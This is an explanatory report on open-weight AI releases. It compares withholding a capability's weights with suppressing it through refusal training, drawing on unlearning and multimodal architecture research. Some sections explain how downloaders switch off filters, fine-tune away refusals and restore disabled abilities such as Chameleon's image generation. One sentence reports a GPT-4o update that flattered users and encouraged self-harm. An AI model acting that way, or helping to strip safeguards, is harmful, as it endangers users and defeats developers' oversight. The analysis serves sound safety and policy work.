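# Withholding Weights versus Suppressing Capabilities in Open-Weight AI Releases

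## What it means to release a model without one of its capabilities

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot recall it after release. Developers sometimes release such a model without one of its abilities. A speech model might be unable to imitate a new voice, for example, or a language model might decline questions about dangerous pathogens. Developers can leave out the parameters that the ability needs, or publish all the parameters after training the model not to use the ability. An ordinary user may see no difference between the two releases, but they may be very different for someone trying to restore the ability.

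### Weights and what a downloader can do with them

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as adjusting these numbers when the model makes mistakes, so that its outputs improve. Weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters, so the two words are nearly interchangeable. The weights come as ordinary files. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two gpt-oss language models has 116.8 billion parameters, takes up 60.8 gibibytes and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

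"Open-weight" means less than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code. Someone who downloads such a model can't repeat its training, but can still run it offline, train it further on new data, merge it with other models, remove parts of it and publish the altered version. People use these freedoms to adapt models to neglected languages or to keep medical records on their own premises.

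Commercial AI services often run a filter beside the model to block harmful requests or answers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the weights can trivially switch off such a filter. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but Özcan and colleagues consider such terms to have limited enforceability.

Not every downloader can do all of this, because serving and retraining the largest models takes substantial hardware and expertise. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore expect misuse of those models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. But they add that a professional team can strip out the safeguards once and republish the result, which people with no special skill can then download. The difficulty of removing a safeguard therefore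 matters mostly for the first person who tries.

### Why a release cannot be recalled

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but it has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have.

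Microsoft tried to withdraw a text-to-speech model eleven days after releasing it, but copies had already spread. The project page for Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), a family of speech models, gives the release date as 25 August 2025. On 5 September the company removed the code after finding that people were using the tool in ways that conflicted with its stated purpose. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a third-party mirror, still offers the largest version, copied from an upload made on 4 September, the day before Microsoft deleted the original. Volunteers have restored the code needed to run it.

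Bengio and colleagues describe takedowns by hosting platforms as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones. But a developer cannot recall weights it has already released, whereas it can still release withheld weights later. If the developer did a poor job of leaving out a capability, people who want to exploit the mistake can keep using the original weights instead of a patched version.

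### One request through a model that handles text, images and speech

To leave a capability out, a developer has to know which part of the model provides it. The easiest way to see this is to follow a request through a model. NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes an open-weight model that takes in and produces text, images and audio. A user might give such a model a photograph of a street, ask aloud for the same street under snow, and then ask for a spoken description of the new picture.

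The network calculates only with numbers, so the photograph and the recording first pass through encoders. An encoder is a smaller network that converts one kind of input into lists of numbers that the rest of the model can use. NAVER Cloud's audio encoder produces 25 such lists for each second of sound.

The model also works with tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. NAVER Cloud uses tokens for speech and images too. A speech tokenizer assigns each 40 milliseconds of speech one of 6,561 codes, and an image tokenizer reduces a picture to a 27-by-27 grid of codes. The encoders preserve fine detail, which helps the model interpret its input. The codes are coarser, but the model can generate them one at a time, as it does words.

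Everything then enters the backbone as a single sequence. The backbone is the large central network that does most of the computation and holds most of the knowledge. Here it has 36 layers and represents each item as 4,096 numbers, which it revises layer by layer. An output head then converts the result into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The system picks an entry, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Because NAVER Cloud added the image and speech codes to the text vocabulary, the system can pick a piece of a picture the same way it picks a word.

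An image decoder with 2 billion parameters turns the grid of codes into pixels and fills in the texture that the codes leave out. For the spoken description, an audio decoder turns speech codes into a sound wave. The speech codes carry little information about who is speaking, so a speaker encoder also converts a recording of a person into numbers that the audio decoder needs to imitate that voice.

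Encoders, output heads and decoders are interface components, which translate between the outside world and the backbone's internal form. This model needs both its backbone and its decoder to make pictures. The backbone has learned which codes depict a snowy street, for example, but only the decoder can turn those codes into pixels.

Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the work differently. A network called the Thinker takes in all the media and writes text. A second network, the Talker, uses that text and the Thinker's internal results to generate speech tokens, which a third component turns into sound. Qwen Team offers the model only through an online interface, so outsiders cannot download any of it. If the team published the weights, it could leave out the Talker and release a model that understands speech and answers in writing. NAVER Cloud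 could not divide its backbone in a similar way.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and refusal training

Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and for text the task is usually to predict the next token. The result is a base model, which has broad abilities but no training in following instructions or refusing requests. This stage takes a lot of computation. OpenAI reports 2.1 million processor-hours for training gpt-oss-120b. NAVER Cloud first trained its model on text alone, then trained only the new image and speech entries in the vocabulary while keeping the existing text parameters fixed. It then trained every parameter on a further 2.3 trillion tokens. The same backbone parameters now handled text, images and sound, so nobody can simply delete "the image part" of them.

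Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more selective set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples show the desired response, while in reinforcement learning the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. NAVER Cloud used four supervised stages and made text half of the first stage's data to keep the model's language skills stable. The post-trained checkpoint is the version a developer saves after instruction and safety training. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, adjusting the same numbers that the developer adjusted.

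Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline certain requests. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Refusal training changes how the model responds to a request but does not necessarily change the model's knowledge, and a model has to recognise a dangerous question to decline it. OpenAI warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the released models to bypass the refusals.

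### Withheld, suppressed and never learned

Withholding means publishing a model without some of the parameters that a capability needs. For example, a smaller VibeVoice model, built for real-time speech, comes with 25 ready-made voices, but AEmotion Studio notes that Microsoft does not publish the component that would let users create new ones. Microsoft (2025) said it supplied the voices in this form to reduce the risk of deepfakes and to speed up responses.

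Suppression means publishing all the parameters after altering them so that the model no longer shows a capability. The refusal training of gpt-oss is an example, because the published parameters still contain whatever the model learned about forbidden subjects. Suppression can also work without refusals. Meta disabled image generation in Chameleon, a text-and-image model, before publishing it, and outsiders later restored the capability.

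A developer can also try to prevent the model from learning the capability by filtering the relevant material out of the training data. OpenAI did this too with gpt-oss, using filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove hazardous biosecurity text before pretraining. Filtering does not guarantee this result, however, and Casper and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's filtering was ineffective. A developer therefore has to test whether the model learned the capability anyway.

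These cases differ in where the relevant parameters are. Withheld parameters are on the developer's machines, and someone could steal them or the developer could later publish them. Suppressed parameters are in the copy that every user downloads. If the model never learned the capability, no one has parameters for it, so Tse and colleagues say that a downstream user cannot reactivate it. A user may still be able to teach it from scratch. The distinction matters in practice because, as Glarou and Jaggi (2026) observe in *DETER*, further training can rapidly undo unlearning applied after pretraining, whereas models with filtered pretraining data resist such training for longer.

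A latent capability is an ability that a model does not show but can regain with far less effort than learning it from scratch. Suppressing a capability risks leaving it latent, and so does carelessly withholding weights, if the missing part is minor and the backbone still holds the rest of what the capability needs.

### The claim behind withholding

The argument for withholding parameters is that recovering the capability should then take more data, computing, skill and time than if it were only suppressed. A user who lacks the parameters must find or train replacements, while a user who has the suppressed parameters need only change them. This is an empirical claim, and it could be wrong either because a withheld capability is easy to rebuild or because a suppressed one is hard to restore.

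Withholding part of a model protects a capability only to the extent that the part is hard to replace, which depends partly on what other people have published. NAVER Cloud, for example, used an existing image tokenizer and kept it unchanged throughout training, and the tokenizer's creators had already released decoders for it. If NAVER Cloud had published the model without its own image decoder, users could have tried one of those. The pictures would probably have been worse, since the older decoders handle only square images, but withholding 2 billion parameters would have given little protection.

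The claim could also fail if suppression improves. Researchers are working on tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. They want removing a safeguard to take about as much effort as retraining. If they succeed, withholding would have little advantage over suppression, and developers would have less reason to accept its main drawback, which is that removing parameters may also remove useful abilities.

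### What the developer has to decide

To release a model without one of its capabilities, a developer first has to find which parameters the capability depends on. The architecture then determines whether the developer can leave them out. A modular architecture, which uses connectors to join separate networks for separate media, often has a natural place to separate them. Early fusion, in which one network trains from the start on text and other media in a shared sequence, may have none. The releases of speech models and Chameleon provide a way to check these expectations.

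If the weights behind a capability can't be cleanly separated from the rest, the developer can suppress the capability or, if it plans ahead, train the model differently. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a pretraining method that directs what the model learns from selected data into separate modules, which a developer could then withhold. They tested it on models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, which Tse and colleagues still call small.

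The developer then decides which versions of the model to publish, either including the base model or releasing only the post-trained checkpoint. It may also add safeguards that are separate from the weights, such as filters or watermarking steps that run alongside the model. Before publication, the developer has to test both the released version and the versions that others could make from its weights.

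Last, the developer decides how much credit to give the measure in its safety framework, the document that sets out which risks would stop a release. The decision depends on residual risk, which is the risk the developer judges to remain after its safeguards. Tse and colleagues argue that for open-weight models, this judgement depends largely on whether safety training survives further training by others. They want developers to report the judgement with wider uncertainty than for a model behind a controlled interface.

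## Finding which parameters a capability depends on

To leave a capability out of a release, a developer first has to identify the parameters the capability depends on, then find out whether removing them would damage the abilities it wants to keep. For some capabilities, the developer can identify these parameters from the model's design. For others, it has to experiment on the trained network, and in a model trained in the ordinary way, such experiments rarely find a clean separation between the parameters the capability needs and those other abilities need.

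### A test in two parts

The basic experiment is a dependency test, in which researchers remove a set of parameters, usually by setting them to zero, and measure the model again. The set is a good candidate for withholding only if performance on the unwanted task falls to the level of a model that never had the capability, while performance on the wanted tasks barely changes. A model without the capability would score 25 percent by guessing on a test with four possible answers, and close to zero on a test of writing working programs.

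Zeroing any large group of parameters does some harm, so the developer should also zero an equal number of other parameters as a control and compare the results. The choice of wanted tasks matters too, because a developer who removes knowledge of dangerous pathogens and then checks only history and grammar will miss any harm to ordinary medicine.

### Interfaces and knowledge

Some capabilities can't work without an interface component. In NAVER Cloud's model, speech and voice imitation depend on the audio decoder and the speaker encoder. Typed answers to typed questions use neither, so deleting both components would leave those answers exactly the same. The developer can tell this from the model's architecture before running any tests. If it wants to keep speech in a few ready-made voices, it must keep the audio decoder and can delete only the speaker encoder.

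A model has no separate component for chemistry. A question about making a nerve agent enters as text, passes through every layer of the backbone and produces a text answer, just as a question about baking soda does. Many of the parameters that help answer the first question probably also help answer the second. Programming raises the same difficulty, since malicious software and accounting software are written in the same languages. The developer can't tell from the model's architecture which parameters to remove, so it has to search for them.

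### Where knowledge sits in the backbone

In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran both parts of the dependency test on programming. They estimated how much each parameter mattered for predicting computer code and for predicting Wikipedia articles, then set to zero parameters that ranked near the top for code but not for Wikipedia. The table gives their results for zeroing at most 0.5 percent of the parameters in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters.

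| Version of the model | Programming (HumanEval) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.8% | 81.5% | 78.6% |
| Code-related parameters zeroed | 0.0% | 18.0% | 68.4% |
| Equally many others zeroed | 59.8% | 74.5% | 77.8% |

The code-related parameters pass the first part of the test, because the model can no longer program without them, but fail the second, because it also loses most of its mathematical ability. The control shows that the amount removed does not explain this loss. Even zeroing at most 0.1 percent of the parameters halved the mathematics score, while programming remained at 28.7 percent. The overlap between programming and mathematics varies between models. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the cut that eliminated programming lowered mathematics from 68.5 to 55.5 percent, compared with 63.5 percent for the control.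 These are single runs, so small differences mean little.

Kum and colleagues also repeated their search after compressing or adapting the models. The new search found between 22 and 73 percent of the original parameters, but setting the original parameters to zero still eliminated, or nearly eliminated, the models' ability to program. Such a search therefore finds parameters that programming depends on, but does not show that they are the only ones involved.

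Two capabilities can also depend on each other even when their most important weights hardly overlap. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compares the sets of weights that matter most for several capabilities. For every pair, the shared weights make up less than 3.3 percent of the two sets combined. Removing one set could still impair another capability, perhaps because a weight can contribute to a task without ranking among the most important for it. A developer therefore needs to run the second part of the test even when two sets barely overlap.

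None of this proves that sharing causes the damage. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested that more directly in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models on Wikipedia and varied how far each one kept biology separate from other subjects. They then applied three unlearning methods, which use further training to make a model lose a subject, to all six. When the loss in biology was equal, the models with the greatest separation lost about a quarter as much on other subjects as the ordinary model did under two of the methods. Under the third, the ordinary model lost only about 1.3 times as much as they did. Medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the researchers tracked separately as biology's neighbours, lost more performance than distant subjects. The models were small, with 254 million parameters, and the training that separated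 biology may have changed other things about them. But the result supports the ordinary expectation that the more two subjects share, the more removing one damages the other.

### Removing experts from mixture-of-experts models

Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts design, which seems to make it easier to remove the weights behind a capability. Each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If all of a model's knowledge of chemistry were in one expert, the developer could publish the model without that expert.

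Experts do not divide subjects neatly among themselves. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons, or individual computing units, inside the experts of six mixture-of-experts models. For each kind of text, such as code or medicine, they picked the 6.25 percent of neurons that contributed most. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, and samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 percent, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance. The models therefore do have specialised neurons, but these sit in experts that also serve other subjects, and on average only 28 to 40 percent of the neurons picked for one kind of text were exclusive to it.

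When Zhou and colleagues zeroed the top 10 percent of neurons for code, all six models scored zero on HumanEval. Removing a random 10 percent never lowered the score on any task by more than 16 points. This is strong evidence for the first part of the dependency test. There is no comparable evidence for the second part, because the researchers tested each damaged model only on tasks in the subject they had removed. The overlap between subjects gives reason to expect losses in other subjects too.

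Their results also show two ways to misread the effect of zeroing neurons. In Qwen3.5, zeroing the neurons they had found with free-form Chinese text lowered the score on a Chinese multiple-choice exam from 84 to 77 percent, while zeroing those they had found with Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered it to 37 percent. A developer who searches with one format may therefore miss parameters that the model uses in another. In an older Qwen model, accuracy on medical questions rose from 15 to 46 percent after they removed the medical neurons. It rose because the intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of 500 questions and the damaged one mostly chose "yes" or "no", not because the model's medical knowledge had improved.

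Another problem is that many experts are redundant. OLMoE, one of the models in this research, uses eight experts per layer for each token. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports that at the early and middle layers tested, removing the seven most heavily weighted of those eight hardly raised the model's average prediction error. At the last layer, removing two raised it noticeably. Almost any choice of experts in the redundant layers will therefore pass the second part of the test, and a developer might wrongly conclude that it has separated a capability from the rest of the model when it has only removed experts that hardly matter. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) describes a similar imbalance for arithmetic. Removing the 70 least important experts, about 27 percent of the total, lowered accuracy roughly as much as removing a single important one, while removing the 40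 most important reduced accuracy to zero.

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) decided against removing the experts the model relied on most when processing hazardous text, because doing so would severely damage general ability. Instead, they added new experts and trained the model to concentrate the hazardous knowledge there. In one Qwen model, removing the added experts lowered the score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, from 80.8 to 32.4 percent. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 80.1 to 77.2 percent.

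That average doesn't show how much of the decline was in biology and health. These subjects make up 15 percent of MMLU's questions, but in the three models that Jin and colleagues treated, they accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the overall decline from the original models. Even a method designed to separate capabilities removed some legitimate biology knowledge, so developers should report scores for neighbouring subjects separately.

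### Why locating a fact does not show where to remove it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a map of where a model holds a piece of knowledge can be a poor guide to where to delete it, so making such a map first may not save a developer effort.

Causal tracing is a method for finding which layers of a model carry a fact. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J predicts "Seattle" with 92 percent probability. Researchers scramble the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to nearly zero. They then copy the internal results of a few layers from the intact run into the scrambled run. If the model predicts "Seattle" again, those layers were carrying the fact.

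Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts and also tried to overwrite each one at several layers. Knowing where tracing had found a fact barely helped predict where edits would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. Some layers were good places to edit whether or not the fact appeared to be there. They repeated the comparison for erasing facts, which is closer to what a developer wants, and tracing was again almost no help.

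They suggest this happens because information builds up gradually as it passes through the layers, so a change at one layer can override what others contribute. The experiments covered short factual statements in models of up to 6 billion parameters, and removing a whole field of knowledge may work differently. These findings don't conflict with the results on programming, where the researchers removed parameters and measured the effect instead of relying on a map. But they show why the removal experiment is necessary, and they suggest that a model can stop stating a fact after a change in one place while other layers still carry it.

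Maps of this kind are hard to check because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the locations themselves. They trained models on the personal details of groups of invented people, and training on each group could change only its own randomly chosen 5 percent of the eligible weights. They then applied existing unlearning methods and scored how well the changes matched the right weights, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515. A simple method given the true locations scored 0.915, and its deletions better withstood later training meant to restore the addresses.

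So precise removal can work when the location is known. But Boglioni and colleagues caution that knowledge in an ordinary model may not be concentrated in a small set of parameters. They suggest confining sensitive material to chosen parameters during training instead.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A small example shows how deletion differs from suppression, and how shared parameters undermine deletion. Suppose a network takes 100 numbers. Its first layer computes two hidden features, *h*₁ and *h*₂, each a weighted sum of the 100 inputs with any negative result replaced by zero. The second layer uses these features to compute output A, which the developer wants to keep, and output B, which the developer wants to remove. The surrounding software acts on an output only if it is above zero. For one input, *h*₁ = 4 and *h*₂ = 2.

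In the simplest case each output has its own feature:

A = 2*h*₁ = 8

B = 3*h*₂ = 6

To withhold B, the developer deletes the output weight 3 and the 100 weights that produce *h*₂. Output A is still 8, and it stays correct for every other input. A user who wants B back has to collect inputs with known correct values of B and fit a new feature to them. The new feature has 100 unknown weights, since the multiplier 3 can be folded into them. Each example gives one equation, so the user needs at least 100 examples.

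To suppress B instead, the developer keeps all the weights and adds a bias, a fixed number, of −1,000:

B = 3*h*₂ − 1,000 = −994

The software now ignores B, and an ordinary user sees the same behaviour as before. But anyone who opens the file can change −1,000 back to zero and get 6 again, without examples or training. If the developer had disguised the bias, one example with the correct answer would show that the output is 1,000 too low. Refusal training alters far more than one number, so it takes more work to reverse.

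Now suppose that both outputs use both features:

A = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ = 6

B = *h*₁ + 3*h*₂ = 10

If the developer deletes *h*₂, output B falls from 10 to 4, but output A changes from 6 to 8 and is now wrong. Deleting both features destroys both outputs, just as a larger model can lose its mathematical ability along with its programming ability.

The developer could delete only the two weights that connect the features to B. Output A stays at 6 and output B disappears, so this cut passes both parts of the dependency test. It gives little protection, though, because the published network still computes *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the user only has to find two new weights, *u* and *v*. The input above, where B should be 10, gives 4*u* + 2*v* = 10. A second input with *h*₁ = 3 and *h*₂ = 1, where B should be 6, gives 3*u* + *v* = 6. The only solution is *u* = 1 and *v* = 3, so the user can restore B with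 two examples instead of 100.

### When the backbone makes a replacement cheap

Large networks can behave the same way. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, constructed a case in which the released output is always zero and so carries no information about the correct answer. A single training step restores the capability, because the feature that feeds the output already distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. They also attached an output head with zeroed weights to a language model of 160 million parameters and retrained only the head. The number of steps needed to restore the capability varied widely between versions of the head, although their outputs at release were equally uninformative. The amount of information in a model's output at release is therefore a poor measure of how much training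 is needed to restore a capability.

Removing an interface component can block a model's output without removing the underlying ability. Without its image decoder, NAVER Cloud's model couldn't produce pictures and its text answers wouldn't suffer, but the backbone could still generate the right image codes. A replacement decoder would only have to learn how codes correspond to pixels, and its developer could create training data by running ordinary photographs through the public image tokenizer.

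Sometimes a replacement needs no training. If a developer published Qwen Team's Thinker without its Talker, a user could pass the Thinker's written answers to any public text-to-speech program. The speech might sound flatter, since the Talker also draws on the Thinker's internal results. Withholding the Talker would protect the particular quality of its speech but do little to stop people from making the model talk.

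It is less clear which parameters voice imitation depends on. A developer can withhold the speaker encoder and release the audio decoder, but the decoder has already learned to generate speech in whatever voice the encoder's numbers specify. The protection then depends on how hard it is for users to produce suitable numbers without the encoder.

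## How a multimodal architecture decides what can be left out

A multimodal model's architecture determines how images and audio enter and leave the backbone. Whether a developer can delete part of the model without harming the rest depends on that route. The architecture also affects how hard the deleted part is to replace.

Researchers often classify these models by how early they combine different media. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, define late fusion as

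output = *G*(LLM(*P*(*E*(*m*))))

Here *m* is an image or a recording, the encoder *E* extracts its features, the projection *P* converts them into a form that the language model (LLM) can read, and *G* is an output head that the developer attaches afterwards. Early fusion uses a single network:

output = Transformer(*T*(*m*))

In this formula, *T* turns every medium into items in one shared space, and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes them all. Mid-fusion models keep separate encoders but feed the encoders' features into a jointly trained backbone.

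An and colleagues treat the depth of fusion as independent of what a model can produce. The outputs matter more to a developer deciding what to leave out. Llama 4, for example, processes image features together with text from its first layers but produces only text, so it contains no image generator for Meta to remove. Sixteen of the 43 models that An and colleagues compare produce only text.

### An image encoder joined to a language model

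Muse Glimmer, which Meta released as an open-weight model on 10 August 2026, has one of the simplest multimodal designs. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), it joins an image encoder of about 2 billion parameters to a language model of 28 billion, the backbone. The encoder cuts a picture into patches 14 pixels square and converts each patch into a list of numbers. After 50 layers, it merges each block of four neighbouring patches into one item, so a picture 448 pixels square would give 1,024 patches and then 256 items. A projection converts the items to the format that the backbone uses for text, and they enter its 52 layers alongside the words of the prompt.

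The model outputs only text tokens, from a vocabulary that NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) puts at 202,048 entries. No component turns those tokens into a picture, so Meta had no image-output path to disable. Because the lack of image generation follows from the design, a reviewer can't use it to judge Meta's safeguards.

Meta could have withheld image understanding instead by deleting the encoder, without changing the answers to typed questions. The files for one download format are already partly divided this way, since Meta's *Muse Glimmer* lists a vision projector in addition to the compressed language model. For example, a developer worried that people would use a model to identify faces in photographs could publish only the language model. But the model would also lose its ability to read charts and documents, because the same encoder handles images of every subject.

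### Adapters around an unchanged language model

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an even more separable design, in which Meta trained extra components around a finished language model without changing any of its parameters. For images, Meta added an encoder with 850 million parameters and inserted a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer of the language model to give it access to the image features. Removable parts like these can be large. In the largest version, the cross-attention layers add about 100 billion parameters to the original 405 billion.

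A speech encoder with 1 billion parameters and an adapter with about 100 million convert each 80 milliseconds of sound into an input that the language model can process like a token. For speech output, the team used a proprietary text-to-speech system that takes the language model's text and some of its internal representations as input.

When Meta published the Llama 3.1 language models in July 2024, it withheld the speech encoder, speech adapter, text-to-speech system, and image and video components. The Llama Team wrote that the multimodal models were still under development, and did not present withholding them as a safety measure. Later that year, Meta released two Llama 3.2 models with image adapters. It had again left the language parameters unchanged, so developers could replace Llama 3.1 with the new models without losing any text ability.

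This design will always pass the second part of the dependency test, because removing the adapters restores the original language model. The Llama Team chose it partly because it guaranteed that text performance would not suffer. The team also wanted to develop the vision and language parts in parallel, avoid competition between media during training, and save computation when the model processes images.

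The same experiments suggest that withholding the speech input components would give limited protection. The Llama Team added speech understanding to a text model by training only components outside it, and others could do the same with the published weights. The team pretrained its speech encoder on about 15 million hours of recordings, then used 230,000 hours of transcribed speech and 90,000 hours of translations, among other data. Others could avoid much of that work by starting from a public speech encoder.

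Speech output is even easier to replace with ordinary text-to-speech software, as in the earlier example of Qwen Team's Thinker. The Llama Team's tests give some idea of how much quality a user would lose. When the component that controls rhythm and intonation had access to the language model's internal representations, listeners preferred its speech to that of a comparable system without this access 60 percent of the time.

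### A separate network for speech

Qwen's Omni models also keep speech output in a separate component, the Talker, but Qwen Team trains it to work with the Thinker. In the open-weight model described in Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the Thinker has 30 billion parameters and the Talker has 3 billion. For every 80 milliseconds of speech, the Talker predicts one code, a module of 80 million parameters adds codes for acoustic detail, and a network of 200 million parameters turns all the codes into a sound wave. These three speech components make up less than a tenth of the model.

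Qwen published this model in three versions. The Instruct version contains both the Thinker and the Talker. The Thinking version, which reasons at length before answering, and the Captioner version, which describes recordings, contain only the Thinker and reply in writing. Anyone can download the Talker with the Instruct version, so Qwen was not withholding speech for safety. But the other two versions show that the model can work without the Talker. Users of the Instruct version can also switch the Talker off, which saves about 10 gigabytes of memory. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (2026) used only the Thinkers of two Omni models to predict who would speak next in meetings, a task that involves listening and watching but not talking.

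The Talker depends less on the Thinker in Qwen3-Omni than in Qwen2.5-Omni. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a Talker that receives the Thinker's text and internal representations. For Qwen3-Omni, Qwen Team stopped passing on the internal representations of text, reasoning that the words carry effectively the same information. The Talker still receives features of the sound and images in the conversation, which it needs for tasks such as translating speech while preserving the speaker's tone.

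This change lets other software, such as a safety filter, check or rewrite an answer before the Talker speaks it. It also makes the Talker easier to replace, because a substitute needs little from the Thinker except text. Users may therefore find it easy to replace a component that a developer can cleanly detach.

An architecture that separates speech from text may still combine voice imitation with ordinary speech. Qwen Team reports that in Qwen3.5-Omni, the prompt for the Talker, which generates speech, specifies the voice to imitate and can include encoded audio. If Qwen Team published the Talker, deleting a speaker encoder might not remove its ability to imitate voices.

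### Early fusion with a shared vocabulary

Chameleon, Meta's early-fusion model from 2024, has no separate network for generating pictures. *MoMa* (2024) describes how an image tokenizer converts a 512-by-512-pixel picture into 1,024 codes from a set of 8,192. As in NAVER Cloud's model, the image codes and text tokens share one vocabulary, which has 65,536 entries in Chameleon, and the same layers process both.

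The last step of each prediction shows what a developer could leave out. At every position in the sequence, the backbone produces a list of numbers, *h*. The output head has a row of weights, *w*ᵢ, for each vocabulary entry *i*, and uses it to compute a score:

*s*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h*

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A higher score makes the entry more likely. The developer could delete the 8,192 rows for image codes, an eighth of the head, and withhold the image decoder. This would not make written answers worse. If the model gave "cat" twice the probability of "dog" before the deletion, it would still do so afterwards, because *h* and the rows for those words would not change.

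The deletion removes very little of the model. In a model with 7 billion parameters that represents each item as 4,096 numbers, the image rows would contain about 34 million parameters, or half a percent of the total. The developer cannot remove much more without losing image understanding, because the model reads pictures through the same codes it uses to draw them. To read pictures, it still needs the part of the tokenizer that turns them into codes and the input table that turns those codes into numbers for the backbone. If a model uses a single table for both input and output, as some language models do, deleting the image rows would also stop it from reading pictures.

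The backbone keeps the ability to predict images because training spread that ability through its layers. When the model makes a prediction during training, the backbone receives a correction:

∂*L*/∂*h* = Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) *w*ᵢ

*L* measures the error, *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave entry *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for the correct entry and 0 for all others. The left side measures how a small change in *h* would change the error. Training passes this measurement back through all the layers to adjust them, so they learn to produce an *h* from which the head can identify the next image code with a weighted sum. Deleting the image rows afterwards does not change those layers. Likewise, the small network worked through by hand still computed its hidden features after losing the two weights that connected them to output B.

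A user would therefore have to replace the rows but would not have to retrain the model to compose pictures. This fits the history of Chameleon, which Meta released with image generation disabled, an ability outsiders later restored. To remove the ability itself, a developer would have to find parameters in the shared layers that serve only image generation. Attempts to remove programming ability from language models also damaged their mathematical ability, which suggests that this would be difficult.

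### Shared attention with separate generation weights

Some recent models let the media interact throughout the network but give image generation its own weights. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, BAGEL. Each layer has two full sets of weights, called experts. Text and the pictures the model is interpreting go through the understanding expert, and the pictures it is generating go through the generation expert. These assignments are fixed, unlike those in a mixture-of-experts language model, where a router makes them. The two experts share attention, the step in which each item draws on information from other items, so the generation expert can use the whole conversation.

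BAGEL generates an image by refining random noise into a compressed picture, which a decoder then turns into pixels. Deng and colleagues took the decoder from FLUX, an existing image generator, and kept it unchanged during training.

BAGEL has 14 billion parameters and uses 7 billion for any one item. A developer could delete the generation expert, which is about half the model. The model would still answer questions about a photograph exactly as before, provided the photograph entered only through the encoder for understanding, but it could no longer create or edit pictures. In conversations that include pictures the model has drawn, later text can also use results from the generation expert, so removing that expert could change some written answers.

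The understanding expert would remain. The generation expert relied on its results during training, so the understanding expert has probably learned to represent prompts in ways that help with drawing. Even so, an equivalent replacement for the generation expert would need about 7 billion new parameters, compared with tens of millions for the image rows in a model like Chameleon. Deng and colleagues assembled 5.1 trillion tokens of training data, of which 3.7 trillion were for image and video generation.

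A user who accepts lower quality has a less demanding option in the external diffuser, which Deng and colleagues also discuss. This design connects an existing language model to an existing image generator through a small trainable adapter. They say it often learns quickly from little data and can score well on standard tests. But the language model has to compress the whole conversation into a few items for the image generator, which can lose information when the conversation is long. *G²TR* (2026) describes a related model, InternVL-U, whose developers added a specialised image-generation head to an existing multimodal backbone.

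Withholding BAGEL's generation expert would therefore do little to stop people from making pictures, since a user could connect the remaining model to a public image generator. It might do more to limit abilities that require the generator to draw closely on the conversation, such as editing the same photograph repeatedly in response to detailed instructions, though how much more would depend on the best available substitute.

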